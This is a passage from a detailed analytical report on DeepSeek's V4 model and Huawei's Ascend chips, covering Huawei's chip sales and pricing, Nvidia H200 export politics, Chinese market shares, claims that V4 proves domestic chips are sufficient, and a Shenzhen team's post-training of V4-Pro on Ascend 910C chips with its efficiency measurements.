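When a company has already sold everything it can make, a new order joins the end of the queue. Suppose Huawei delivers 750,000 chips evenly between April and December, or about 83,000 a month. New orders for 200,000 chips would then add about two and a half months to the wait without increasing the number of chips Huawei sells that year.

Huawei can earn more from the same number of chips by charging more for them. The Information reported on 3 April, three weeks before V4's release, that the price of the 950PR had risen by about 20%. Tom's Hardware and The Deep Dive still reported a 20% rise after the release. There is no sign of a second increase once customers could use V4, but contract prices are private, so one might have gone unreported.

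On these figures, V4 could have added at most about $2 billion to Huawei's revenue in 2026 by raising prices, out of a total increase of $4.5 billion. This limit assumes that V4 caused the whole 20% price rise and that all $12 billion came from chips sold at the higher price. The same chips would have brought in $10 billion at the old price. The real effect of the price rise is probably much smaller, because Huawei also sells other chips and some customers may have agreed their prices earlier.

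The estimate holds only if Huawei would have sold all its chips without V4. If some 950PRs would have gone unsold, V4 mattered more. Unsold 950PRs seem unlikely, since even the older 910C sold out, as *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in late August.

### V4-Pro's price

DeepSeek launched V4-Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens, Gordon reports. OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25 for the same amount, and the Chinese company Moonshot charged $4 for its model Kimi. V4-Flash cost $0.28.

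V4-Pro thus cost 12 times as much as V4-Flash, although it uses less than four times as many parameters for each token. One likely reason is that V4-Pro takes up far more memory, so each copy occupies more chips. DeepSeek forecast that V4-Pro could become much cheaper in the second half of 2026, once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes "ship at scale", and warned that capacity would be tight until then. The statement is good evidence that DeepSeek itself was short of chips, although it had an interest in blaming its suppliers for its prices.

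A temporary discount makes early demand harder to judge. DeepSeek took 75% off the price until 5 May, which brought V4-Pro's output down to about $0.87 per million tokens. The launch offer lasted less than two weeks and was an inexpensive way to win over developers, although the low price attracted more requests when the company was short of chips. Reuters reported a rush for Huawei's chips while the offer was running, so some of the use that cloud companies were seeing may have depended on the discount.

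DeepSeek's forecast was never clearly tested, because the company began redirecting V4-Pro requests to the newer V4.1-Flash on 14 September, before Huawei Cloud's service based on clusters of Ascend 950 chips was due to open. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives 30 September as the planned launch date in China.

V4.1-Flash cost customers about a quarter as much per token as the August version of V4-Pro. It also needs far less computation per token, which could explain most of the price difference even if chips had become no easier to get.

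### Huawei's deliveries in the second half of the year

Reuters' sources expected mass production of the 950PR to begin in April and full-scale shipments to follow in the second half of the year. The Deep Dive puts the start of mass production in March. Huawei was clearly delivering systems by September, but the number of 950PRs delivered is unknown.

At its annual conference on 17 September, Huawei announced that customers had installed more than 1,000 supernodes with the older 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each had the full 384 chips, that is more than 384,000 chips, over half of the 910Cs that Patel and colleagues think Huawei shipped in 2025. The 910C was therefore still a large part of Huawei's business in 2026, which is another reason to think the average 950PR brought in less than $16,000.

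Huawei also brought forward the 950DT, the chip with the faster memory. In June, Chen Lin, the head of Huawei Cloud's China business, said Huawei would install it in its own cloud in August instead of the fourth quarter. TrendForce took this from the Chinese site Mydrivers, which also expected DeepSeek to release V4.1 in June and perhaps V4.2 in August. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September, so the site's forecasts for DeepSeek's models were poor, but the chip's date came from a named executive. An August start in Huawei's own data centres would let customers rent the chip earlier, though not necessarily buy it earlier.

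Huawei plans to release its next generation of chips in 2027, with the 960DT training chip in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) that the 960DT is three quarters ahead of schedule and that Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand.

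Supply was still limiting Huawei's sales at the end of September, five months after V4's release. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said then that he did not expect the company to threaten Nvidia outside China for some time, because it lacked the capacity to supply even its Chinese customers.

### Nvidia's H200 in China

Nvidia's chips were the main alternative, but hardly any arrived before August. By May, the US had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. But according to Tom's Hardware, US rules required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while the Chinese government told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

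Beijing then relented slightly. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get approval to buy a limited number of H200s for training. The total approved might be under 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which cites the Financial Times. Each purchase needed separate approval from China's state planning agency. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of their remaining allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

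By early November, around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and intermediaries had brought in small numbers by other routes.

Nvidia's sales figures show that some trade had begun. H200s made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in its second quarter, ServerNews reports. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is not far below the average of $3 billion a quarter implied by Huawei's forecast. Nvidia cannot have counted most of the Hong Kong stockpile as sold, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each.

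On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress, who had replaced Jensen Huang the week before, gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the US had issued new export rules a day earlier. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke more generally of national security changing the company's market. Either government could have made further sales unattractive, and the timing alone does not show which one did.

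Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. That is roughly $115,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, or about seven times the maximum average revenue per 950PR implied by Huawei's figures. The H200 is only two to three times as fast as the 950PR, so buyers were probably also paying for Nvidia's software and for a chip they could train on.

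### Market shares

In most estimates, Chinese chips outsold foreign ones in China in 2026, but the estimates differ on how much business Nvidia kept. The table compares forecasts by the research firm Bernstein, from ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), with TrendForce's, from Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026).

| Share of the Chinese market | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
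|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (Bernstein) | About 40% | About 8% |
| Huawei (Bernstein) | About 40% | About 50% |
| All foreign suppliers (TrendForce) | 34% | 21% |
| Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon (TrendForce) | 46% | 56% |
| Chips that Chinese internet companies designed for themselves (TrendForce) | 20% | 23% |

Bernstein and TrendForce must be measuring different things, since Bernstein gives Nvidia alone a larger share of the 2025 market than TrendForce gives all foreign suppliers. Bernstein's forecast of 8% for Nvidia may be too low. It came before the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales, and DIGITIMES (2026) reported in October that Nvidia's share of AI chips in Chinese data centres had fallen by about a third in the first half of the year. A fall of a third from 40% would leave about 27%.

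Huang gave an even lower figure in the spring, saying Nvidia's share had fallen to zero from about 95% before the export controls. He was campaigning against the controls, and a large drop supported his argument.

Xu, who had the opposite reason to exaggerate, said in September that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, but conceded that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect. Three weeks later, DIGITIMES reported that Nvidia's lead over Huawei had shrunk by 80% in a year, so Nvidia was still slightly ahead by that measure. Both statements could be true if DIGITIMES's figures covered an earlier period than Xu's. Huawei was at least close to Nvidia by autumn and is likely to end the year ahead because Nvidia's licensed shipments have stopped.

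Other Chinese makers also benefited. TrendForce forecasts that chips internet companies design for themselves will grow from 20% to 23% of the market, and Alibaba presented a new one, the Zhenwu V900, in September. Huawei can expect competition from the largest internet companies, which are its best customers.

### How much of the demand V4 caused

Reuters wrote that V4 had "turbocharged" demand for Chinese chips, and Tom's Hardware attributed the demand largely to the model. This is a reasonable reading, since the enquiries came within days of the release, the earlier buyers reportedly had V4 in mind, and Huawei's chips could run the model from the first day. Day-one support probably mattered most to the smaller cloud and rental companies, which cannot spend months adapting a model to an unfamiliar chip and which appear in the reports only after the release.

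The blocked H200s look like a bigger cause, at least by size. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong equal about 1.3 million 950PRs in FP8 speed and about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. China's government was keeping out more computing power than Huawei planned to deliver in 950PRs all year. If those chips had gone to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in the spring, they would have had far less reason to queue for Huawei's chips, with or without V4.

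Beijing's guidance on purchases also favored Chinese chips. Officials could approve or refuse each H200 purchase, and they asked companies to use Chinese chips for inference, the task the 950PR was built for. Bernstein's analysts described a push for domestic suppliers to cover as much as 80% of demand. Companies under this pressure would have bought Ascend chips even without V4, though perhaps fewer or later.

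General growth in AI use could by itself account for Huawei's forecast. In December 2025, four months before V4, TrendForce predicted that China's market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60% in 2026. Huawei's forecast of $12 billion is a 60% increase, so Huawei could reach it by keeping its share of the market if the market grew as TrendForce predicted.

Reuters reported in October that the same three internet companies had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules. The orders were worth more than $35 billion at list price, almost three times Huawei's forecast. Orders on that scale for a weaker American product suggest a general shortage of computing power more than a preference for Huawei.

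It may not be possible to give each cause a percentage, because they depended on each other. V4 also runs on Nvidia's chips, so by itself it created demand for computing power of any make. The block on H200s and Beijing's guidance turned that demand towards Huawei. If H200s had been freely available, V4 might have led to more chip sales for Nvidia than for Huawei. Without V4, buyers would still have needed chips for other models, including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen.

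Huawei's order book and the cloud companies' usage records could narrow the range. The order book would show how much each customer ordered before January, between January and V4's release, and afterwards. Orders that customers placed before the first reports about V4 cannot be due to it. The usage records would show what share of the cloud companies' 950PRs' working time goes to V4. If most of that time went to the companies' own models, V4 would be a minor cause of the orders.

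Orders for other Chinese chips could also help show whether V4 increased demand. Cambricon supported V4 on its release day, but some smaller makers did not. If orders rose equally for both groups, the H200 shortage and government policy would be the likelier explanation. A larger rise for the chips that could run V4 would suggest that V4 increased demand. The comparison would need figures for orders rather than revenue, because a maker that has sold out cannot increase its sales even if demand rises.

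## The May 2026 argument that V4 proves Chinese chips are good enough

On the day DeepSeek released V4, He Hui, who directs semiconductor research at the consultancy Omdia, told Baptista and colleagues that Ascend's support for the model "shows that top Chinese AI models can now run on Chinese hardware". Four days later TechInsights (2026), a semiconductor research firm, credited V4 with GPT-5-class performance on Huawei chips "that weren't supposed to work".

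Others relied more directly on the model's results. China AI Dispatch's *The Stack*, a newsletter on the Chinese press, cited V4-Pro's 80.6% on SWE-Verified alongside the claim that "an entire domestic chip ecosystem" had proved itself by getting V4 running on eight kinds of chip within a day. On 7 May the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) cited V4's memory savings in long contexts to argue that V4 and Ascend had shown a "non-CUDA path is viable". Analytics Drift (2026), another newsletter, made the strongest claim, that "frontier AI is now achievable without Nvidia".

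These statements mix three claims. V4 is good evidence that Ascend chips can serve a competitive model, much weaker evidence that they can do so at competitive cost and scale, and almost no evidence that they can train one.

### What coding scores show about a chip

The argument from coding is that Ascend chips can support a competitive model, because V4 runs on them and its scores are close to those of the best American models. The conclusion follows, but the scores support it less than they seem to.

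A benchmark score depends on the model's parameters and the test settings. Any chip that runs V4 correctly does the same calculations, apart from small rounding differences, so the model scores nearly the same on Nvidia chips as on Huawei's. CAISI, for instance, ran V4-Pro on Nvidia hardware and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. V4-Pro's 93.5% on LiveCodeBench therefore doesn't show how fast Huawei's 950PR is.

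The scores show that V4 is worth serving, and running it successfully on Ascend shows that the chip can serve it. He Hui claimed no more than this. The claim is correct, except perhaps for the word "now", because Huawei's engineers had already run R1 on Ascend chips in 2025. The bigger change with V4 was that several Chinese chips supported it on release day.

Bad software can still spoil a model's answers, as Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM did with V4-Pro for more than a week. Running a full set of benchmarks on Ascend would therefore be a useful check on Huawei's kernels, especially because Huawei converted parts of the model to shorter number formats.

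Lian Jye Su, Omdia's chief analyst, told Baptista that the partnership showed DeepSeek's models could deliver similar performance on Huawei and Nvidia hardware. This is plausible if he meant the quality of the answers, but it can't be right for speed per chip, because Nvidia's B200 is about five times as powerful as the 950PR. Su added that Huawei still trails Nvidia technologically and that it is hard to move developers away from Nvidia's software.

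Coding scores don't measure how fast the hardware runs the model. Speed matters because an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and a slow system delays each one. ChinaTalk quotes the Chinese reviewers BusinessAlert, who found V4 "too slow" even to carry out work that a stronger model had planned. But users of DeepSeek's service cannot tell which chips it is running on, so the slowness may have nothing to do with Ascend.

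### Why long context is better evidence

Long contexts strain memory, the 950PR's weak point, and V4's design reduces that strain. So V4's long-context ability, unlike its coding scores, has this connection to Huawei's hardware.

The table gives the time each chip would take, at its peak memory bandwidth, to read the cache for a million tokens once. That cache would be about 70 gigabytes for V3 and about 5 gigabytes for V4-Pro.

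| Data read from memory | Ascend 950PR | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache of V3's size | 44 ms | 15 ms |
| KV cache of V4-Pro's size | 3 ms | 1 ms |
| One chip's share of V4-Pro's weights (eight chips) | 68 ms | 23 ms |

The 950PR would take 29 milliseconds longer per token than the H200 with a cache of V3's size, but it takes only 2 milliseconds longer with V4-Pro's. The smaller cache also lets more people use the chips at once. Eight 950PRs running V4-Pro have room for nearly 30 conversations of a million tokens, but only two would fit if each needed a cache of V3's size.

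V4's design therefore turned a job that was barely practical on the 950PR into a practical one. It also helps Nvidia's chips, but the 950PR gains more because its memory is slower.

CGTN overstated this when it wrote that chips for such models no longer need "enormous high-bandwidth memory" and that V4 in effect sets the specification for future hardware. A smaller cache does not shrink the model's weights, and a busy system reads almost all of them at every step. On eight chips, reading them takes the 950PR 45 milliseconds longer than the H200. Huawei evidently still sees a need for fast memory, because it gave the 950DT two and a half times the 950PR's bandwidth.

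Some commentators also argued that DeepSeek had designed V4 for Chinese chips. FundaAI (2026), an investment newsletter, described V4 as "deeply customized" for accelerators other than Nvidia's, most notably Ascend. The blogger Digital Life Kha'Zix, whom ChinaTalk translates, pointed to three features: the MXFP4 number format, kernels written in TileLang, and MegaMoE, which overlaps communication with computation. But MXFP4 is an open format, TileLang also works on Nvidia chips, and the MegaMoE kernel that DeepSeek published at launch runs only on Nvidia chips. MXFP4 and TileLang make V4 easier to move between chips, which would be useful to any developer unsure of its chip supply.

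The argument matters to customers only if V4 is also useful in long contexts, and the outside evidence for that was limited but encouraging. Another blogger in ChinaTalk's article, Large Model Observer, tested V4 on four software projects, adding features round by round so that the model had to reread the whole project. V4 invented few details, which the blogger considered difficult for other Chinese models. It sometimes dropped requirements in large projects but could nearly always fix this after a reminder. Daniel Dewhurst, an engineer who tried V4 after its release, told Reuters that open models were closing the gap in cost, long context and coding, though he wanted independent evaluations before trusting the benchmarks.

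### Cost and scale

To support its argument about cost, CGTN cites a calculation that an unnamed engineer posted on social media. The engineer estimated that hardware for V4-Flash costs 40% to 60% less with an Ascend 950 supernode than with a comparable Nvidia system. CGTN doesn't give the prices behind the estimate or name the Nvidia chip.

Prices from later in 2026 allow a rough check. If Huawei ships as many 950PRs as planned, its revenue forecast implies that each brings in at most about $16,000. In October, an H200 with its share of the server cost about $115,000 on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier.

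| Chip and price | Price per TB/s of memory bandwidth | Price per FP8 TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR at $16,000 | $10,000 | $17 |
| H200 at $115,000 (October 2026) | $24,000 | $58 |
| H200 at $38,000 (a year earlier) | $8,000 | $19 |

At the October 2026 price, the 950PR costs 58% less than the H200 for the same memory bandwidth, which is within the engineer's range. At the earlier price, the H200 was slightly cheaper by that measure. The comparison may also overstate Huawei's advantage, because its revenue per chip may not include the rest of the server. Ascend's cost advantage, if it has one, seems to come mostly from the scarcity of Nvidia chips in China, so a buyer in another country might not get it.

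V4's low price to users is even weaker evidence. DeepSeek ran the model on more than one kind of chip, and it sold V4-Pro at a steep discount for the first days. Chris McGuire, one of three fellows who assessed the model in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), thinks government subsidies probably helped keep DeepSeek's prices down. He gives no figures, but possible subsidies are another reason not to infer what a chip costs to run from the price of a token.

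The evidence on scale counts against the optimists' argument, because Chinese chips could be good enough to handle individual requests and still be far too few to meet demand. Even DeepSeek lacked the chips to offer V4-Pro widely. ChinaTalk estimates that the 750,000 950PRs Huawei planned for 2026 equal one week of American chip production, adjusted for quality. If one B200 counts as five 950PRs, that week's output would be 150,000 B200s.

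### The claim that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend chips

Some accounts get the facts wrong. Analytics Drift wrote that DeepSeek had succeeded by "training and deploying on Huawei's Ascend 950 hardware". AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves* likewise treats V4 as showing that near-frontier models can be trained without Nvidia's software.

The dates make this very unlikely for the Ascend 950. Huawei's engineers were reportedly tuning their software for V4 in February 2026, so DeepSeek must have largely finished the model by then. Huawei sent out samples of the 950PR only in January and began selling it on 20 March. The 950DT, the training version, was not yet on sale when V4 came out.

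A few samples could not have done the work either. A common rule of thumb puts pre-training at six operations per active parameter per token. For V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, that comes to

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

A single 950PR running at 30% of its peak FP8 speed would need more than 400,000 days for this. To finish in a month, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,600 of them running without interruption, and it would have needed them before the chip was on the market.

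The mistake probably came from Huawei's claim that its chips did part of V4-Flash's training, which some writers applied to the whole V4 family. CGTN's account is also easy to misread. It describes 15 months of work to move V4 to Ascend, during which DeepSeek rewrote more than 200 core operators, training runs repeatedly crashed and Huawei sent engineers to help. The crashes and the visiting engineers match the Financial Times' story about R2. CGTN says the work ended in a "working pipeline" but doesn't say that the pipeline trained V4.

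DeepSeek didn't disclose which chips it had used to train V4 when it released the model (The Standard, 2026), and the technical evidence since then points to Nvidia. Later coverage also describes large-scale training on Ascend as still to come. In October, Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026) called Chinese chips adequate for inference but unproven for frontier training. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) described full training on the Ascend 950 as a possible next step for DeepSeek and Huawei.

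### A first serious workload for Huawei's software

The newsletter AI Proem's *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia* makes a narrower, more defensible argument. It argues that V4 matters because it gives CANN a "reference workload", an important model that many people want to run and that engineers can therefore use to improve the software. The article accepts that V4 does not show that Huawei can replace Nvidia in frontier training or that CANN has matched CUDA.

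The improvement would work as a loop. Cloud companies run V4 on Ascend and find the slow operations, Huawei's engineers write better kernels, and DeepSeek designs its next model around the chip's strengths. That model is easier to run, so more customers try Ascend. For a Chinese buyer who can't get Nvidia chips, the choice then depends more on whether Ascend is good enough for a particular job than on whether it is better than Nvidia's chips.

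*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the same exchange from the companies' side. Huawei had chips but no frontier laboratory to prove them, and DeepSeek was a frontier laboratory that could not buy the computing power it needed. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had stated by December that its own operations had validated Ascend for inference.

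The loop does not guarantee that Huawei catches up, because Nvidia's software improves in the same way. V4's throughput on Nvidia's GB300 rose fivefold between the release and June. Huawei gains on Nvidia only if its software improves faster, though customers without access to Nvidia chips benefit from any improvement in Huawei's software.

A researcher at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, similarly judged that V4 had not narrowed the American lead but showed China's domestic ecosystem taking shape. The researcher was probably Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings' China centre, though translated coverage obscured the name. Eight days before V4's release, Chan told a House committee that China was pursuing "a full-stack approach to AI development", from chips to applications (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) also found the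 model itself disappointing but counted its integration with Chinese chips as progress.

### The distillation objection

Another objection is that V4 may have gained some of its ability from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a developer might send the stronger model thousands of programming problems and train its own model to produce similar answers. DeepSeek openly distills from its own specialist models, but US officials and companies accuse it of also distilling from American models without permission.

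The day before V4 came out, the White House accused China of stealing American AI laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had made similar accusations in the preceding months. Jessica Brandt, another Council on Foreign Relations fellow, concluded that V4's capabilities reflect "at least in part" illicit access to American technology. In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

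DeepSeek has said it did not intentionally use synthetic data generated by OpenAI. This denial does not cover data generated by other companies' models or OpenAI output that DeepSeek collected unintentionally from the web.

The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times responded more broadly after the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies in October to remove DeepSeek's products. Its *华盛顿徒劳地望着DeepSeek尾灯开罚单* (2026), whose title mocks Washington for writing tickets while DeepSeek's tail lights recede, dismisses the department's security warnings as speculation without a single proven case. It presents the distillation charge as a reaction to R1's success and notes that DeepSeek's newest model ranks high on a web development leaderboard. But the timing of an accusation doesn't affect whether it is true, and a distilled model can also rank high.

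If the accusations are correct, distillation most likely helped V4's coding, much of which seems to come from post-training. It does little to explain V4's efficiency in long contexts, because DeepSeek couldn't learn how to build a smaller KV cache from another model's answers. No public estimate separates the contribution of American models from DeepSeek's own work. V4-Pro did worse on unfamiliar tasks in CAISI's private tests, which could result from heavy distillation or from too much exposure to public benchmarks.

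The objection matters for the larger claim that China can now produce competitive models without American hardware. American companies' computing power would have generated the distilled answers, so V4 would depend on it indirectly even if DeepSeek had trained the model entirely on Huawei's chips. The objection doesn't affect the case for serving V4 on Ascend, because a chip does the same arithmetic wherever the training data came from.

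### The dispute over export controls

In April, shortly before the release, Nvidia's then chief executive Jensen Huang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first. He argued that the US gains when Chinese developers build on American chips and software. In his view, if the controls force them off Nvidia, they will improve a rival system, and the US will lose the influence that comes with supplying them.

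AI Proem thinks V4 makes this argument look more reasonable, because DeepSeek delayed the model almost three months to prepare it for Ascend. Weijin Research (2026) expects tighter controls and better Chinese hardware to gradually displace Nvidia's system, layer by layer.

McGuire draws the opposite conclusion. He considers V4 uncompetitive with the leading American models, cites estimates that the US is about seven months ahead, and notes that DeepSeek couldn't serve V4-Pro to most customers. He also accepts US officials' claim that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips. In his view, the controls are working, and closing the remaining loopholes would extend the American lead from months to years.

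The shortage is McGuire's best evidence, because DeepSeek admitted to it. But disagreements in China as well as the US were holding up H200 shipments, so American policy was not the only cause. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in mid-May, around ten Chinese companies reportedly had licences for up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Counterpoint Research. That could have meant up to about 750,000 chips, but Beijing let in only a small fraction.

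The controls probably account for part of the seven-month lag, but nobody has shown how much. ChinaTalk describes problems at DeepSeek that had little to do with chips, including the loss of core researchers and the company's failure to build a business that could fund larger models. It also puts Western venture capital at six times the size of China's.

If DeepSeek did use smuggled Blackwells, that suggests Chinese chips were not yet good enough to replace Nvidia's for training, as McGuire argues. But it also weakens another part of his case, because it means the controls failed to keep Nvidia's best chips from one of the companies they were meant to constrain.

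Huang's case also has gaps. He had a commercial interest in selling to China, and V4 did not quite lead to the outcome he feared, because it ran well on Nvidia chips from the first day. Chinese buyers were also still paying steep prices for H200s in October. V4 shows that the controls give developers a reason to prepare for Ascend, but it does not yet show that developers prefer it.

Michael Horowitz, the third of the Council on Foreign Relations fellows, thinks adoption matters more than the lag. He argues that a cheap, open, second-tier model can spread quickly, especially in poorer countries. This would extend Chinese influence in AI but would not necessarily increase Huawei's sales, because anyone can run V4's weights on Nvidia chips and Huawei lacked the capacity to supply even its customers in China.

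The two sides also tend to treat different controls as one policy. Restrictions on selling Nvidia's chips push Chinese buyers towards Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how many chips Huawei can deliver. Capacity observed in April that the controls behind the rush for Ascend were also holding back its production. Huang objects to the restrictions on chip sales. A government could relax those and keep the restrictions on machines, which would take some demand away from Huawei without helping SMIC expand. But Chinese laboratories would then have more Nvidia chips to train on, which McGuire wants to avoid.

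## Training V4 further on Ascend 910C chips, June and July 2026

On 5 June 2026, six weeks after DeepSeek released V4, the Shenzhen government announced that a local team had post-trained V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters. Many developers instead train a small add-on and leave the original model fixed, which takes far less memory. The team published a technical paper in July. The announcement and the paper are good evidence that Ascend chips can do the calculations needed to train a model this large, but weak evidence that they could pre-train one.

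### The June announcement

The team came from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and worked with Huawei, the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that the cluster had "at least 1,000" chips. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) describes Huawei as leading the work, although the Chinese accounts name the institute first.

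*国产算力成功完成万亿级AI大模型全参数后训练*, an article in the newspaper 证券时报, reports that training ran for more than 1,500 steps without interruption or error. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and the system adjusts the parameters once. The team described itself as the first third party known to have post-trained all of V4-Pro on Chinese chips. Huawei's engineers took part, so "third party" here means someone other than DeepSeek.

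The Shenzhen team started from the weights that DeepSeek had published, but parts of the announcement made the achievement sound larger. The government text in 新浪财经's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级AI大模型* (2026) contrasts running an existing model with training one "from zero", then concludes that Chinese chips can now handle the training of top models.

Four days later, Kuai Keji's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026) added that the project had taken one month and that each step took 27 seconds.

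### How the July paper relates to the June run

*SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly describes the same project. It comes from the same team at the institute and reports training V4 on the same chips for the same purpose, solving operations research problems. The speeds also match. The paper's measurements imply that each step took about 78 seconds at the start and 27 seconds after a 2.93-fold improvement.

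The task results probably come from later runs, because the training set had grown from the 3,000 examples Kuai Keji reported in June to the roughly 10,000 used for the paper's main results.

The paper gives the cluster size for only one run, which trained V4-Flash on 128 "NPUs" in eight servers. Each of these NPUs has 64 gigabytes of memory, half as much as a 910C, so the team evidently counted the two dies in each chip separately. vLLM's guide supports this, since it lists eight 128-gigabyte chips per server. The run therefore used 64 chips.

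The best available figure for V4-Pro is the 1,000 chips in the June announcement. The Chinese accounts describe a "thousand-card" cluster, and if they also counted each die as a card, the cluster had only about 500 chips.

### Model FLOPs utilisation

The paper's main measure of efficiency is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful training computation. It can be estimated as

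MFU = (6 × *N* × *T*) / (*t* × *n* × *P*)

where *N* is the number of active parameters, *T* the number of tokens in a step, *t* the time per step, *n* the number of chips and *P* the peak speed of each. The 6 is an approximation. Each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition to process a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. Time spent waiting or moving data lowers the MFU, and so does repeating a calculation to save memory.

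The formula also allows a rough check on the number of chips. The paper's measurements for V4-Pro use batches of 1,024 texts. If each text had 8,192 tokens, the length in the team's published fine-tuning settings, a step would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. With the 34.9% MFU reported by Kuai Keji and an assumed peak of 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second per 910C, about 340 chips could finish that step in 27 seconds. If the texts were three times as long, it would take about 1,000 chips. The paper does not give the text length for V4-Pro, so the official figure may be right, or it may cover the whole cluster rather than just the part that trained the model.

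### Where the time went at first

The team began with an open-source training recipe, which reached an MFU of 11.67%. Communication between chips took up 52.2% of kernel running time. The table breaks down this communication time by how the recipe splits the work.

| How the recipe splits the work | Time communicating per step | Share of all device time |
|---|---|---|
| Within layers, and between copies of the model | 19.7 s | 25.2% |
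| Between groups of layers (pipeline) | 15.0 s | 19.2% |
| Between experts | 5.9 s | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.2 s | 0.2% |

Traffic between experts added little overhead, which the team attributes to the supernode's fast connections. Larger overheads came from splitting individual layers across chips, which then have to combine their partial results, and from splitting the model into a pipeline. Each group of chips in the pipeline holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group, so a slow group delays the others.

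Computation was also inefficient. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the useful computation in training, took only a third of the computing time. Computing took less than half of the device time, so matrix multiplication took only about 16% of the total, which largely explains the low MFU.

V4's sparse attention reduces the computation needed to run the model on long texts, but it took about a quarter of the computing time in training on this chip, more than the model's two main types of matrix multiplication combined. For each token, the chip has to fetch selected entries scattered across memory and, when calculating adjustments, write results back to the same places. In the slowest of these kernels, the vector units were calculating only 9.5% of the time.

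Much of the remaining time went to small operations. A single step launched more than 206,000 kernels, including 40,063 that only converted numbers from one format to another. Those conversions took 6% of the computing time.

### Raising utilisation to 34.22%

The team first changed how it divided the model among the chips. The original recipe split each layer four ways because memory was limited. The new version splits the attention layers only two ways and keeps each expert whole, so there are fewer partial results to combine. It also divides the pipeline into smaller stages and interleaves them, so chips spend less time waiting for one another.

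The team rejected DualPipeV, a pipeline schedule that builds on DeepSeek's work and suited its Nvidia cluster. DualPipeV overlaps traffic between experts with computation, but that traffic made up only 14.5% of communication on the Ascend cluster. The schedule would also have made each NPU hold two pieces of the model, and the NPUs were already using up to 54.6 of their 64 gigabytes of memory.

AdamW, the method the team used to update the parameters, normally keeps three extra 32-bit numbers for each parameter. For V4-Pro, these take up about 19 terabytes, more than 20 times the size of the published weights. To save more accelerator memory, the team stored these numbers in the host processors' memory and moved them to the accelerators in pieces. While an accelerator updated one piece, it received the next and sent back the previous one, so the transfers added little time.

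The chips also had to pause before sending tokens to the experts, because they could not prepare the transfer until they had the token count for each expert. The team used this pause to run the one expert that processes every token.

### Rewriting the kernels

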